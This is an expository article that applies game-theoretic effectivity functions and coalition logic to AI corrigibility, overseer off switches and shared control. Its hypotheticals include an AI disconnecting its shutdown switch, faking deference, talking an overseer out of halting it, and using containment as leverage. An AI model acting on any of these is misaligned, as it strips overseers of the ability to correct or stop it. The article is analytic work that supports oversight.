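# What an AI system can force alone and what it can force only jointly with its overseers

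## Forcing an outcome: game forms, coalitions and an AI with an off switch

In game theory and in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, an effectivity function lists what each group of participants can guarantee whatever everyone else does. Economists and mathematicians devised it to describe committees, voting rules and legal rights. Logicians later built formal languages on it, and the same kind of list can describe an AI system that works under human supervision. Suppose an overseer, meaning a person with authority to approve, correct or stop the system, holds an off switch. The overseer can bring about some outcomes alone, the system can rule out others alone, and some outcomes need both of them. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers and does not work to prevent them. An effectivity function can describe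 the part of corrigibility that concerns who can guarantee what, but not the part that concerns what the system tries to do.

### The rules without the preferences

A game form consists of a set of agents, a set of choices available to each agent, a set of possible outcomes, and a function that assigns one outcome to every combination of choices. For example, an electoral system assigns a winner to every combination of ballots that voters could cast.

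Preferences are missing from this description on purpose. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus, 2017) obtains a game from a game form by giving each player a preference over the outcomes, so a single form yields many games. One can therefore write down the game form for an AI system and its overseer before settling what the system wants, or whether "wants" is the right word.

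In a small example, an AI system has prepared a plan. The system can act on the plan or revise it, and the overseer can allow the system to go on or halt it. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. If the overseer halts the system, the outcome is $o$, in which the system is off. If the overseer allows it to go on, acting leads to $d$, the AI's own plan, and revising leads to $r$, a revised plan.

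| | Overseer allows | Overseer halts |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | $d$ | $o$ |
| AI revises | $r$ | $o$ |

The switch works, in the sense that both entries under "halts" are $o$. Nothing the AI can choose here gets around it.

### What a coalition can force

A coalition is any group of agents, including a single agent, everyone, or nobody. Its members need not have an agreement or a common interest. A coalition can force a set of outcomes if its members have a joint choice that guarantees an outcome in that set, whatever the others choose.

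People care about particular outcomes, but we speak of sets of outcomes because an agent's choice usually narrows the possibilities without determining a single one. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) illustrates this with the right to work. A young job-seeker picks a profession, and each profession has a range of possible incomes. The job-seeker's income within that range depends on competitors and on much else outside anyone's control.

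In symbols, let $N$ be the set of all agents, $C$ a coalition, $s_C$ a joint choice by its members, $s_{N\setminus C}$ a joint choice by everyone else, and $g$ the function from choices to outcomes. The effectivity function $E$ assigns to each coalition $C$ the list $E(C)$ of sets it can force:

$$X \in E(C) \iff \text{there is an } s_C \text{ such that, for every } s_{N\setminus C},\; g(s_C, s_{N\setminus C}) \in X.$$

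Kroupa and Teheux (2014) use the same definition in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*. The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because the coalition must commit to one choice that succeeds against every reply.

In the off-switch table, if the AI acts, the outcome is $d$ or $o$ depending on the overseer, so the AI can force $\{d,o\}$. If it revises, the outcome is $r$ or $o$, so it can force $\{r,o\}$. The overseer can force $\{o\}$ by halting and $\{d,r\}$ by allowing. Together, the AI and the overseer can pick any cell of the table, so they can force any of $\{d\}$, $\{r\}$ and $\{o\}$. The empty coalition, which has no members, makes no choice and can force only $\{d,r,o\}$.

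Whoever can force a set of outcomes can also force any set that contains it, because every outcome in the smaller set is also in the larger one. Adding these larger sets completes the lists.

| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force | Larger sets that follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $\{d,o\}$, $\{r,o\}$ | $\{d,r,o\}$ |
| Overseer | $\{o\}$, $\{d,r\}$ | $\{d,o\}$, $\{r,o\}$, $\{d,r,o\}$ |
| Both | $\{d\}$, $\{r\}$, $\{o\}$ | every other non-empty set |
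| Nobody | $\{d,r,o\}$ | none |

The overseer alone can shut the system down. The overseer can also guarantee that it stays on, but not what it then does, because the AI chooses between $d$ and $r$. The AI cannot guarantee any single outcome, nor can it keep itself running, which would require forcing $\{d,r\}$. It can block its original plan by revising, which forces $\{r,o\}$. The overseer can also block the plan by shutting the system down, so carrying it out takes both parties.

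The set $\{d,o\}$ is on both individual lists because the AI can guarantee it by acting, after which either outcome may follow, and the overseer can guarantee it by halting, after which only $o$ can follow. Being able to force "the plan or off" therefore doesn't give the overseer any power to steer the system toward the plan.

Another game form shows how much a list of this kind can leave out. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (Peleg and Holzman, 2017), a survey of the field, describes a kingmaker example due to Hurwicz and Schmeidler. Player 1 names either player 2 or player 3 as king, and the king picks any alternative. Player 1 can guarantee nothing alone, since the king decides. Neither can player 2 or player 3, since the other may be named king. Any two players together can guarantee any alternative. Player 1 can name the other member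 of the pair as king, who then picks the alternative they agreed on, while players 2 and 3 can agree to pick the same alternative whoever is king. The effectivity function therefore treats all three players alike, even though player 1 can only appoint the king and only players 2 and 3 can be king.

### One choice for every reply, or a reply to every choice

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the coins either match or do not. Usually one player wins on a match and the other on a mismatch, but the game form needs only the two outcomes.

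Neither player alone can force a match or a mismatch, because whichever side one shows, the other is free to show the same side or the opposite one. Together they can force either outcome, and *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) uses the game to show how agents can jointly have control that they lack individually.

Still, it would be odd to describe the players as helpless. Each has a perfect answer to anything the other might do, and lacks only the knowledge of which answer to give. Game theorists mark this by separating alpha effectivity, which is forcing as defined above, from beta effectivity, in which the two quantifiers change places:

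$$C \text{ is beta-effective for } X \iff \text{for every } s_{N\setminus C} \text{ there is an } s_C \text{ such that } g(s_C, s_{N\setminus C}) \in X.$$

Alpha effectivity implies beta effectivity, because a choice that works whatever the other players do is also a working response to each of their choices. The converse fails in Matching Pennies, where each player is beta-effective for both a match and a mismatch but alpha-effective for neither.

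Equivalently, a coalition is beta-effective for $X$ exactly when the others cannot force the outcome out of $X$. They can force it out only if they have a choice to which the coalition has no response that keeps the outcome in $X$, and beta-effectiveness means they have no such choice. Peleg and Holzman build this into what they call the polar of an effectivity function, the list of what a coalition's opponents cannot prevent.

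The gap between alpha- and beta-effectiveness depends largely on who moves when and who sees what. Peleg works through an example that goes back to Allan Gibbard, in which two people each choose freely between a white shirt and a blue one. If they dress at the same time, neither can make sure that the shirts match. If the second person dresses after seeing the first, the second person's options become rules for responding, and one of these rules, "wear the same color", forces a match. The second person's power to match the shirts, which was only beta-effective, has become alpha-effective because the game form has changed.

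The overseer's effectivity function is the same whether the overseer sees what the AI has chosen before deciding whether to halt it or decides without looking. An overseer who sees the choice has four rules to pick from: always allow, always halt, halt only if the AI acts, and halt only if it revises. These guarantee an outcome in $\{d,r\}$, $\{o\}$, $\{r,o\}$ and $\{d,o\}$ respectively. An overseer who decides without looking can also force the last two sets, because halting guarantees $o$, which belongs to both.

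Anyone who thinks of oversight as informed approval has reason to find that unsatisfactory. An informed overseer can stop the plan while letting a revision through, which is much of what makes supervision worth having. To distinguish this overseer from an uninformed one, we have to record the exact set of outcomes that each choice leaves open, not only which sets contain that set.

This is because alpha and beta effectivity coincide for the working switch. Le Roux and colleagues call a two-player game form determined if, for every way of labelling its outcomes as wins for one player or the other, one of them has a winning strategy. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every set of outcomes, player 1 can force the outcome into that set or player 2 can force it into the complement. One of their examples of a determined form has the same layout as the off switch, with two different outcomes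 in one row and a single outcome repeated in the other. Their examples of forms that are not determined include Matching Pennies without its payoffs.

Randomizing helps, though perhaps less than it first appears. A player who tosses a fair coin in Matching Pennies gets a match with probability one half, whatever the other does. Aumann (1961), *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, covers both notions and considers the average payoffs a coalition can secure when players may choose at random. Alpha and beta then coincide in every two-person game, a consequence of von Neumann's minimax theorem. With three players they can still differ. In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 form a coalition with two joint options, and player 3 also has two options. If both sides take their first option, player 1 gains one unit and player 2 loses one. If both take their second, player 1 loses one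 and player 2 gains one. Otherwise players 1 and 2 get nothing.

No single choice by the coalition guarantees that neither member loses on average. If the coalition takes its first option with probability $p$, player 2 loses $p$ on average against player 3's first option, and player 1 loses $1-p$ on average against the second. These losses cannot both be zero. But if the coalition knows that player 3 takes its first option with probability $q$, it can set $p = 1-q$, and both members then average zero.

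The stricter notion, with definite choices and definite outcomes, is usually the relevant one for questions about shutdown. A fifty percent chance of turning a system off is useful, but it does not guarantee shutdown as an off switch should.

### Committees, rights and authority

Aumann studied cooperative games in which players cannot pay one another. In these games, a coalition's preference for an outcome matters only if the coalition can achieve its share of that outcome, so he had to define "can achieve". He thought alpha effectivity was the more straightforward definition, but suspected that beta effectivity might prove more significant because it matches what coalitions can sustain when the same game is repeated endlessly and the other players have time to respond.

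The effectivity function appeared as a separate object two decades later. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (Moulin and Peleg, 1982) used it to describe blocking power in a committee. The function specifies, for each coalition and each set of outcomes, whether the coalition can force the final decision into that set. Peter Gärdenfors had arrived at nearly the same object in 1981 from the theory of rights. *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) presents his account as follows: a group has a right to a set of social states if it is legally entitled to have the final state lie in that set.

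Peleg's 1998 paper connects the two lines of work, and one of its examples, again from Gibbard, has a structure close to that of the off switch. Angelina may marry Edwin, marry a judge, or stay single. She can force "single" on her own, while Edwin can force only that she does not marry him. The two can force a marriage to each other only by acting together, just as the AI's plan needs one party to act and the other to allow it. The cases differ in that the overseer can turn the AI off, but Edwin cannot make Angelina stay single.

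Logicians then took up the idea. In *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, Pauly (1999) introduced a formal language, now known as coalition logic, for statements of the form "this coalition can guarantee that". Pauly later gave conditions for an effectivity function to come from a game form.

Gärdenfors was describing entitlements, which do not always come with the power to exercise them. A company's rules may entitle a supervisor to turn off an AI system that runs on machines the supervisor cannot reach. This mismatch cannot arise in Peleg's framework, because a game form has to match the powers that the constitution grants. For a deployed AI system, the match depends on engineering, and $\{o\}$ belongs on the overseer's list only if the switch works.

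### Corrigibility as a question of who can force what

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term corrigibility to the AI literature in *Corrigibility*. They worry that a sufficiently able agent would by default have reason to resist correction, even if it understood that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal. An agent will achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to run than by being off, and by keeping the goal than by letting someone replace it.

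They ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

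They add five conditions on the agent's utility function, the numerical measure of what it pursues, for the special case of a shutdown button. The function must give the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. It must favor building other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines corrigibility by a paraphrase of these five conditions.

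The fourth requirement on the general list is already a claim about ability. "The programmers can shut the system down" translates into $\{o\} \in E(\text{overseer})$, and preserving that ability means never moving to a situation where the statement is false. We can check this statement if we know the available choices and their results, without inferring the system's goals from its behavior or internals. The formulation also separates the overseer's power from whether the overseer uses it well. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent: a policy can satisfy the shutdown conditions and do harm on balance, or violate them and do good. Game forms keep the two separate because they contain no measure of benefit.

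Suppose the AI in the example has a third choice, "block", which disconnects the switch and carries out the plan. The outcome is then $d$ whether the overseer allows or halts, so the AI can now force $\{d\}$ alone. Halting no longer guarantees $o$, only $\{d,o\}$, so $\{o\}$ disappears from the overseer's list. Together, the two can still force $\{d\}$, $\{r\}$ and $\{o\}$. The lists therefore show that the overseer can no longer force shutdown without the AI's cooperation, which we would miss if we checked only whether shutdown was still possible.

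Wang applies the approach to containment, the effort to restrict what an AI system can affect. Wang argues that containment requires more than making a system unable to force a breach of its confinement, because a system that can guarantee that no breach occurs may use that guarantee as leverage. The working switch has a milder version of this problem. The AI cannot force its plan through, but it can prevent it, so an overseer who badly needs the plan has reason to bargain.

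Other parts of the 2015 list fit less well, most plainly the one on deception. If the AI talks an overseer out of pressing the button, the overseer still has the choice "halt", and that choice still leads to $o$. Every set therefore stays on its list, even though the second requirement fails completely.

If an AI can block the switch, the overseer's list lacks $\{o\}$, even if the AI never would block it. Soares and colleagues might well count such a system as tolerating correction, but by the test of forcing, the overseer depends on its goodwill. Both descriptions seem right, because the first is about what the system would do and the second is about what the overseer can force.

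The 2015 paper is more concerned with the reverse case, in which an AI is bent on staying on but cannot touch the switch. The list of outcomes the overseer can force is unchanged, but the paper considers it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because more capable systems gain options that their programmers never considered. This matters for any use of game forms here. The table for the working switch has two rows because whoever drew it up thought of two options, and an AI with an incentive to resist has a reason to look for a third.

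## Theorems on what a list of forcible outcomes records

The lists for the off switch came from a table of choices and their results, but in practice the list may come first. Suppose a company requires that the overseer can halt an AI system before it completes an operation, and that the system can always complete an operation it has begun. Could any set of rules give both parties these powers? Pauly answered the general question with a representation theorem, which gives conditions under which an abstract list of powers matches some game form. Other logicians later found a gap in the theorem and repaired it.

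### The playability conditions

Let $W$ be the set of all outcomes and $\overline{X}$ the set of outcomes outside $X$. Pauly called an effectivity function playable if it meets five conditions:

- Liveness: $\emptyset \notin E(C)$ for every coalition $C$. Some outcome always follows, so no coalition can force an outcome from a set that contains none.
- Safety: $W \in E(C)$ for every $C$. Every coalition has at least one choice, and every choice leads somewhere in $W$. (The name has nothing to do with AI safety.)
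- Outcome monotonicity: if $X \in E(C)$ and $X \subseteq Y$, then $Y \in E(C)$. Whoever can force a set can force any larger one.
- Superadditivity: separate coalitions can combine their guarantees. If $C$ can force $X$, $D$ can force $Y$, and no agent belongs to both coalitions, then the members of $C$ and $D$ together can force the overlap $X \cap Y$.
- N-maximality: if $\overline{X} \notin E(\emptyset)$, then $X \in E(N)$. The empty coalition can force a set only if the outcome lands there whatever anyone does. So unless the outcome is bound to fall outside $X$, all the agents together can force $X$.

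Superadditivity holds in a game form because the two coalitions share no members, so no agent has to make two choices at once. If one coalition makes the choice that guarantees $X$ and the other makes the choice that guarantees $Y$, the outcome lies in both sets. With the off switch, the AI can force $\{d,o\}$ by acting and the overseer can force $\{d,r\}$ by allowing, so together they can force $\{d\}$. This reasoning works only if neither party's choice takes options away from the other, which is not true of every real system.

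A union can also have powers that do not follow from those of its parts. In Matching Pennies, each player alone can force only $W$, and combining these powers yields only $W$ again, but the two players together can force a match.

On a finite set of outcomes, N-maximality implies that the agents can jointly force a single outcome, so nothing is left to chance. If the weather also affects the result, it has to count as an agent.

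### Why two parties cannot hold opposite guarantees

Wang proves two useful facts from these conditions. The first is that a coalition never loses power by gaining members. If $C$ can force $X$, the newcomers can at least force $W$, by safety. By superadditivity, the enlarged coalition can then force $X \cap W$, which is $X$.

The second is regularity: if $C$ can force $X$, the agents outside $C$ cannot force $\overline{X}$. The proof supposes the opposite.

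1. $C$ can force $X$, and $N \setminus C$ can force $\overline{X}$.
2. The two coalitions have no member in common, so by superadditivity everyone together can force $X \cap \overline{X}$.
3. No outcome lies both in $X$ and outside it, so $X \cap \overline{X} = \emptyset$.
4. Everyone together can therefore force the empty set, which contradicts liveness.

The company's specification fails this test because it requires that the overseer be able to guarantee the operation stays incomplete and that the system be able to guarantee it is completed. No engineering can deliver both guarantees, so the company has to give up one or make an exception for certain operations.

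Regularity also lets us show, without examining any of the overseer's choices, that the overseer has lost the power to shut down the AI that can disconnect its switch. That AI can force $\{d\}$, so the overseer cannot force $\{r,o\}$. By outcome monotonicity, anyone who could force $\{o\}$ could also force $\{r,o\}$, so the overseer cannot force $\{o\}$ either.

Regularity restates the rule that alpha effectivity implies beta effectivity. The converse fails in Matching Pennies. Wang uses the name $\alpha$-duality for the stronger condition that $C$ can force $X$ exactly when the others cannot force $\overline{X}$.

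This condition determines when it matters who moves first. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) study agents who choose in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier choices. They prove that if the stronger condition holds when everyone chooses at once, no order of moves changes what any coalition can force. The condition holds for the working off switch but not for Matching Pennies.

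### Pauly's theorem and the coalition with no members

Every game form has a playable effectivity function, which is easy to check. Pauly's representation theorem states the converse, that for every playable effectivity function, some game form gives each coalition exactly the listed powers. If the converse held without exception, anyone could confirm that a procedure exists for a proposed division of powers by checking five conditions.

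Pauly's proof builds the procedure out of the list. Each agent submits, for every coalition it belongs to, a set that the coalition can force; a number; and a rule for picking one outcome from any non-empty set. The procedure begins with all the agents in one group and splits them according to the sets they named for that group. It then splits each new group in the same way, and stops when the members of every group agree on that group's set. The final groups do not overlap, so by superadditivity and liveness their sets have at least one outcome in common. The sum of the submitted numbers determines one agent, whose rule picks the final outcome from those the sets share.

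If a coalition can force $X$ on the original list, its members can all name $X$ for every coalition that contains them. The procedure then never separates them, and the outcome must lie in $X$. If a coalition cannot force $X$, the outsiders can name $W$, which places no restriction on the outcome, and one of them can choose a number that lets them pick an outcome outside $X$.

The first half of this argument needs someone in the coalition to name $X$, but the empty coalition has no members. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2013), in *Strategic games and truly playable effectivity functions*, traced the error to this step. The constructed procedure can remove guarantees that the empty coalition had on the list, and it can give the coalition of everyone powers that it did not have there.

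They also showed that the theorem itself is false. Their counterexample has a single agent, and its outcomes are the natural numbers. On its list, the agent can force any infinite set of numbers, and the empty coalition can force any set that leaves out only finitely many. The list meets all five conditions. It satisfies superadditivity, for example, because removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set.

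The set of all numbers except 7 leaves out only one number, so the empty coalition can force it. The outcome is therefore never 7, whatever the agent does. The same argument rules out every other number, yet the outcome has to be a number, so no game form has this list. The list still satisfies the five conditions because superadditivity combines only two guarantees at a time. Applying it repeatedly combines any finite number of them, but never infinitely many.

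*Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (Litak, Pattinson and colleagues, 2018) gives another counterexample, which uses a non-principal ultrafilter. This is a way of sorting the subsets of an infinite set into "large" and "small". Either a subset or its complement is large, but not both. Any set with a large subset is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. Every set with a single member is small.

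Suppose that every coalition, from the empty coalition to the coalition of all agents, can force exactly the large sets. Each condition then follows from one of the sorting rules. But if the empty coalition has the same powers as all the agents together, the agents' choices make no difference, and the outcome should be fixed in advance. No outcome $x$ can be the fixed one, because the set of all outcomes except $x$ is large, so even the empty coalition can force it.

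The repair is to require that the empty coalition's list have a smallest set. In a real game form, this set always exists and is the set $Z$ of outcomes that some combination of choices produces. The empty coalition can force exactly the sets that contain $Z$, including $Z$ itself. Mathematicians call the family of all sets that contain one fixed set a principal filter. Goranko and colleagues call an effectivity function truly playable if it is playable and $E(\emptyset)$ is a principal filter. Their corrected theorem is that an effectivity function comes from a game form if and only if it is truly playable. Kroupa and Teheux later derived the same result from an earlier theorem by Peleg.

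An equivalent requirement is that if all the agents together can force a set of outcomes, they can also force some single outcome in it. The agent in the first counterexample fails this requirement because it could force the set of even numbers but not any particular even number.

Some papers, such as Wang's from 2026, still state the theorem without the correction. The omission makes no difference when there are finitely many outcomes, because a finite list that meets Pauly's five conditions always meets the extra one. The off switch has three outcomes, so it doesn't need the correction. The correction can matter for a model whose outcomes are quantities or endless histories.

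Some lists that fail the extra condition describe coherent situations but leave out a participant. Goranko and colleagues imagine two agents in an environment with infinitely many configurations. Each agent can rule out finitely many, and even together they cannot narrow the possibilities to a finite set. No two-player game form fits this, but a three-player one does. The added player, a "decider", settles whatever the other two leave open, and those two keep exactly the powers they had, separately and together. So when a list of powers for an AI and its overseer fails the extra condition, adding the environment as a player may fix the problem.

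### A language for reading the lists

In coalition logic, which Pauly introduced, entries on these lists can be written as sentences. Besides the usual "not" and "and", the language has an operator for each coalition, and $[C]\varphi$ means that $C$ can ensure that $\varphi$ is true. A model contains many states, each with its own effectivity function. The sentence $[C]\varphi$ is true at a state exactly when the set of all states where $\varphi$ is true is on $C$'s list at that state.

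Each playability condition then becomes an axiom or a rule of inference. Here $\top$ is a statement that is always true and $\bot$ one that is always false.

| Condition | In coalition logic |
|---|---|
| Liveness | $\neg[C]\bot$ |
| Safety | $[C]\top$ |
| Outcome monotonicity | from $\varphi \to \psi$, infer $[C]\varphi \to [C]\psi$ |
| Superadditivity | $[C]\varphi \wedge [D]\psi \to [C \cup D](\varphi \wedge \psi)$, for $C$ and $D$ without common members |
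| N-maximality | $\neg[\emptyset]\neg\varphi \to [N]\varphi$ |

For the working switch, $[\text{overseer}]\,\text{off}$ is true and $[\text{AI}]\,\neg\text{off}$ is false. Operators can also be stacked, as in $[\emptyset][\text{overseer}]\,\text{off}$, which means that, whatever anyone does now, at the next step the overseer will be able to turn the system off. This is a one-step version of the demand by Soares and colleagues that a corrigible agent preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down.

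Despite the error in Pauly's theorem, his axioms for coalition logic still yield every sentence that is true in all game forms. This is because any sentence that fails in some playable model also fails in a finite one, and every finite playable model is truly playable. For the same reason, no sentence of the language distinguishes playable models from truly playable ones. To state the missing condition as an axiom, Goranko and colleagues therefore added an operator meaning "some single outcome that everyone together can force makes this true".

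### A handover that does nothing

The corrected theorem establishes which lists are possible, but different procedures can share a list. *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) illustrates this with a warehouse gate. Two AI-driven robots, $a$ and $b$, simultaneously send commands to the gate's controller. Robot $a$ has the higher authority and can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to $b$. Robot $b$ can only send "open" or "close".

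In one scenario, delegation works and $b$'s command decides what happens to the gate. In the other, when $a$ delegates, the controller closes the gate instead of passing control to $b$.

| | $b$ sends "open" | $b$ sends "close" |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ opens | open | open |
| $a$ closes | closed | closed |
| $a$ delegates, delegation works | open | closed |
| $a$ delegates, delegation is broken | closed | closed |

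In both scenarios $a$ can force the gate open and can force it closed. Robot $b$ can force neither, because $a$ may overrule it. Together they can force either result. The two scenarios therefore have the same effectivity function, although $b$ sometimes controls the gate in one and never does in the other.

Chen and colleagues call the sets on these lists alpha powers. To separate the scenarios, they record actual powers instead. An actual power of a coalition is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible once the coalition has made a particular choice. An alpha power must also contain all of those outcomes, but it may contain others. The idea of actual powers comes from earlier work by Johan van Benthem, Nick Bezhanishvili and Sebastian Enqvist, who called them basic powers.

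With $W = \{\text{open}, \text{closed}\}$, the two kinds of list compare as follows.

| Coalition | Alpha powers, both scenarios | Actual powers, working | Actual powers, broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ |
| $a$ | $\{\text{open}\}$, $\{\text{closed}\}$, $W$ | $\{\text{open}\}$, $\{\text{closed}\}$, $W$ | $\{\text{open}\}$, $\{\text{closed}\}$ |
| $b$ | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ |
| Both | $\{\text{open}\}$, $\{\text{closed}\}$, $W$ | $\{\text{open}\}$, $\{\text{closed}\}$ | $\{\text{open}\}$, $\{\text{closed}\}$ |

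When delegation works, $W$ is among $a$'s actual powers because $a$ has a choice that allows either result. When delegation is broken, $W$ is no longer an actual power, because every choice $a$ has determines whether the gate is open or closed. $W$ is still among $a$'s alpha powers, since anyone who can force the gate closed can also force it to be open or closed. Adding every superset of each actual power gives the alpha powers, but the alpha powers don't determine the actual powers.

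The scenarios differ only in $a$'s row. Robot $b$ has the same powers in both, because each of its commands leaves both results possible while $a$'s choice is unknown. An inspector who studied only $b$'s powers would miss the fault, but could find it by holding $a$'s choice fixed at "delegate" and varying $b$'s command.

The off-switch example has the same limitation. Suppose the AI has a third choice, "defer", which leaves the decision to the overseer. Suppose also that when the overseer allows the system to go on, it can state a preference between the plan and the revision.

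| | Allow, prefer plan | Allow, prefer revision | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts | $d$ | $d$ | $o$ |
| AI revises | $r$ | $r$ | $o$ |
| AI defers | $d$ | $r$ | $o$ |

This addition is substantial because an overseer facing a deferring AI can obtain any of the three outcomes. But every coalition has the same alpha powers as it had for the original switch, and this remains true if deferring is a sham and the AI carries out its plan whichever preference the overseer expresses. Only the AI's actual powers change. They include $\{d,r,o\}$ if deferring is real, and consist of $\{d,o\}$ and $\{r,o\}$ if it is not.

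So when an AI could have decided a matter itself, we cannot tell from a list of guarantees whether it really hands over the decision or only appears to. If robot $a$ had no direct commands and had to delegate every time, $b$'s list would include the power to force the gate open if delegation worked, but not if it was broken. Alpha powers are therefore adequate for checking approval that an AI cannot bypass, but not approval that it seeks at its own discretion.

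Actual powers also distinguish an overseer who sees the AI's choice before deciding from one who does not. With the original switch, only the overseer who sees the choice has $\{r,o\}$ and $\{d,o\}$ as actual powers.

Even actual powers do not record which command produces which result after a handover. Suppose someone crosses the wires, so that after delegation $b$'s "open" closes the gate and its "close" opens it. Every coalition has the same actual powers as when delegation works properly, because the lists contain only results. The crossed wires would still matter to a human overseer who pressed the button marked "stop".

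Coalition logic does not register the distinction between alpha and actual powers. As Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames*, point out, its valid sentences are the same whether one reads $[C]\varphi$ by means of alpha powers or as "some actual power of $C$ contains only states where $\varphi$ is true". Socially Friendly Coalition Logic, which Valentin Goranko and Sebastian Enqvist introduced in 2018, has an operator that does register it. The sentence

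$$[C](\varphi;\ \psi_1, \ldots, \psi_k)$$

means that $C$ has a joint action that guarantees $\varphi$ and still allows the other agents to bring about each of $\psi_1, \ldots, \psi_k$ by a suitable response. For the gate, $[a](\top;\ \text{open}, \text{closed})$ is true if delegation works and false if it is broken. With a more demanding first part, the operator can express a common hope for supervised systems, that the AI keeps some hazard from occurring while leaving the remaining decision to its overseer. Logicians have a complete set of axioms for the case of two agents, but not yet for more.

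### Which lists of actual powers are possible

Chen and colleagues answer Pauly's question for the actual powers of two agents, determining which lists of these powers come from a real procedure. Their answer covers a wider range of procedures than game forms. They work with frames, which are systems of states in which the agents' joint action at one state determines what can come next.

Standard frames rest on three assumptions. Seriality means every coalition always has an available action. Independence means separate coalitions can carry out together whatever each can do alone. Determinism means everyone's actions together fix a single next state. Yinfeng Li and Fengkui Ju argue that each assumption can be too strong, and keeping or dropping each gives eight classes of frame.

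Suppose we drop determinism in the gate example, so that when $a$ delegates, the controller ignores $b$ and tosses a coin. Robot $a$ still has $W$ as an actual power, as it does when delegation works. But now $W$ is also an actual power of $a$ and $b$ together, because even their joint choice leaves the result open. To establish that a decision has passed to the overseer and not to chance, we therefore have to check the pair's list as well as the AI's.

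Four conditions apply in all eight classes:

- The empty coalition has at most one actual power.
- No actual power is the empty set.
- Every actual power of a larger coalition lies inside some actual power of each smaller coalition within it.
- Every actual power of a smaller coalition is the union of some actual powers of each larger coalition that contains it.

The last two describe how choices combine. A joint choice by $a$ and $b$ narrows the outcomes that $a$'s choice alone leaves open, and $b$'s possible choices together cover all of those outcomes.

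Each of the three assumptions, where it holds, adds a condition. Seriality requires every coalition to have at least one actual power. Independence requires that if two disjoint coalitions have actual powers $X$ and $Y$ respectively, the union of the coalitions has an actual power contained in $X \cap Y$. Determinism requires every actual power of the coalition of all agents to contain exactly one state.

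The theorem is that, for two agents and each of the eight classes, a system of lists comes from a frame in the class if and only if it meets the four conditions and the conditions for the assumptions that the class keeps. Chen and colleagues prove a parallel result for alpha powers in the longer version of the paper.

The proof again constructs a procedure from the lists, but this is harder than in Pauly's case. An action meant to leave $X$ open must leave all of it open, so for every part of $X$ the other agent needs an action that leads there. Each pair of actions can also have only one result. Chen and colleagues therefore give each agent three groups of actions. They assign the results required for an action in group 1 to its pairings with the other agent's group 2, those for group 2 to pairings with group 3, and those for group 3 to pairings with group 1. No pair is used twice, so no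 assignment overwrites another.

With three agents, the conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient. Suppose the agents are an AI, an overseer and an outside auditor. The AI belongs to two pairs, one with the overseer and one with the auditor. When all three act, the AI performs a single action, so the outcomes each pair leaves open must be among those that this action leaves open. The conditions require only that each pair's set of outcomes lie inside some set on the AI's list, which could be a different set for each pair. This problem cannot arise with two agents, because two coalitions then overlap only if one contains the other.

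The longer version gives a three-agent system of lists that meets all the conditions but comes from no frame. The corrected version of Pauly's theorem, by contrast, holds for any finite number of agents. A designer dividing powers among an AI, an overseer and an auditor can therefore fully test whether a list of guarantees is possible. If the designer instead specifies what each party's choices leave open to the others, the known conditions can rule out some impossible designs, but a design that meets them may still be impossible.

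## Defining unilateral power, shared control and corrigibility in a single decision

An effectivity function lists everything each coalition can force, but someone responsible for an AI system usually needs to know about one matter at a time, such as whether the system will be off. A yes-or-no matter divides the outcomes into two sets, those where the answer is yes and those where it is no. In *Beyond Ability*, Wang classifies coalitions by which of these sets they can force. This classification helps define unilateral power, shared control and corrigibility, and small changes to the off switch show where such definitions fail.

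### Four positions on one question

Let $\varphi$ be a statement about the outcome, such as "the system is off". A coalition is always in exactly one of four positions.

| Can force $\varphi$ | Can force $\neg\varphi$ | Wang's term |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control |
| yes | no | positive determination |
| no | yes | adverse determination |
| no | no | full inability |

"Adverse" refers only to the direction of the power and does not mean harmful. Replacing a statement with its negation swaps positive and adverse determination but leaves full control and full inability unchanged.

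Wang illustrates adverse determination with a board that needs unanimous consent, where each member can block a motion but none can pass it alone. Wang's example of positive determination is a set of monitors that can each trigger an emergency shutdown. Any monitor can force the shutdown, but none can prevent it alone, because another monitor may trigger it.

With the working off switch, the positions are as follows.

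| Statement | AI | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The system is off | full inability | full control |
| The original plan goes ahead | adverse determination | adverse determination |
| The revised plan goes ahead | adverse determination | adverse determination |

On both plans, the AI and the overseer are like members of the unanimous board. Either can stop a plan, but they can carry it out only together.

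The idea that control runs in two directions is older than Wang's paper. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) develops a logic in which every yes-or-no variable belongs to exactly one agent. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014) explains that the agent who owns a variable can set it to either true or false, which is full control of that variable in Wang's sense.

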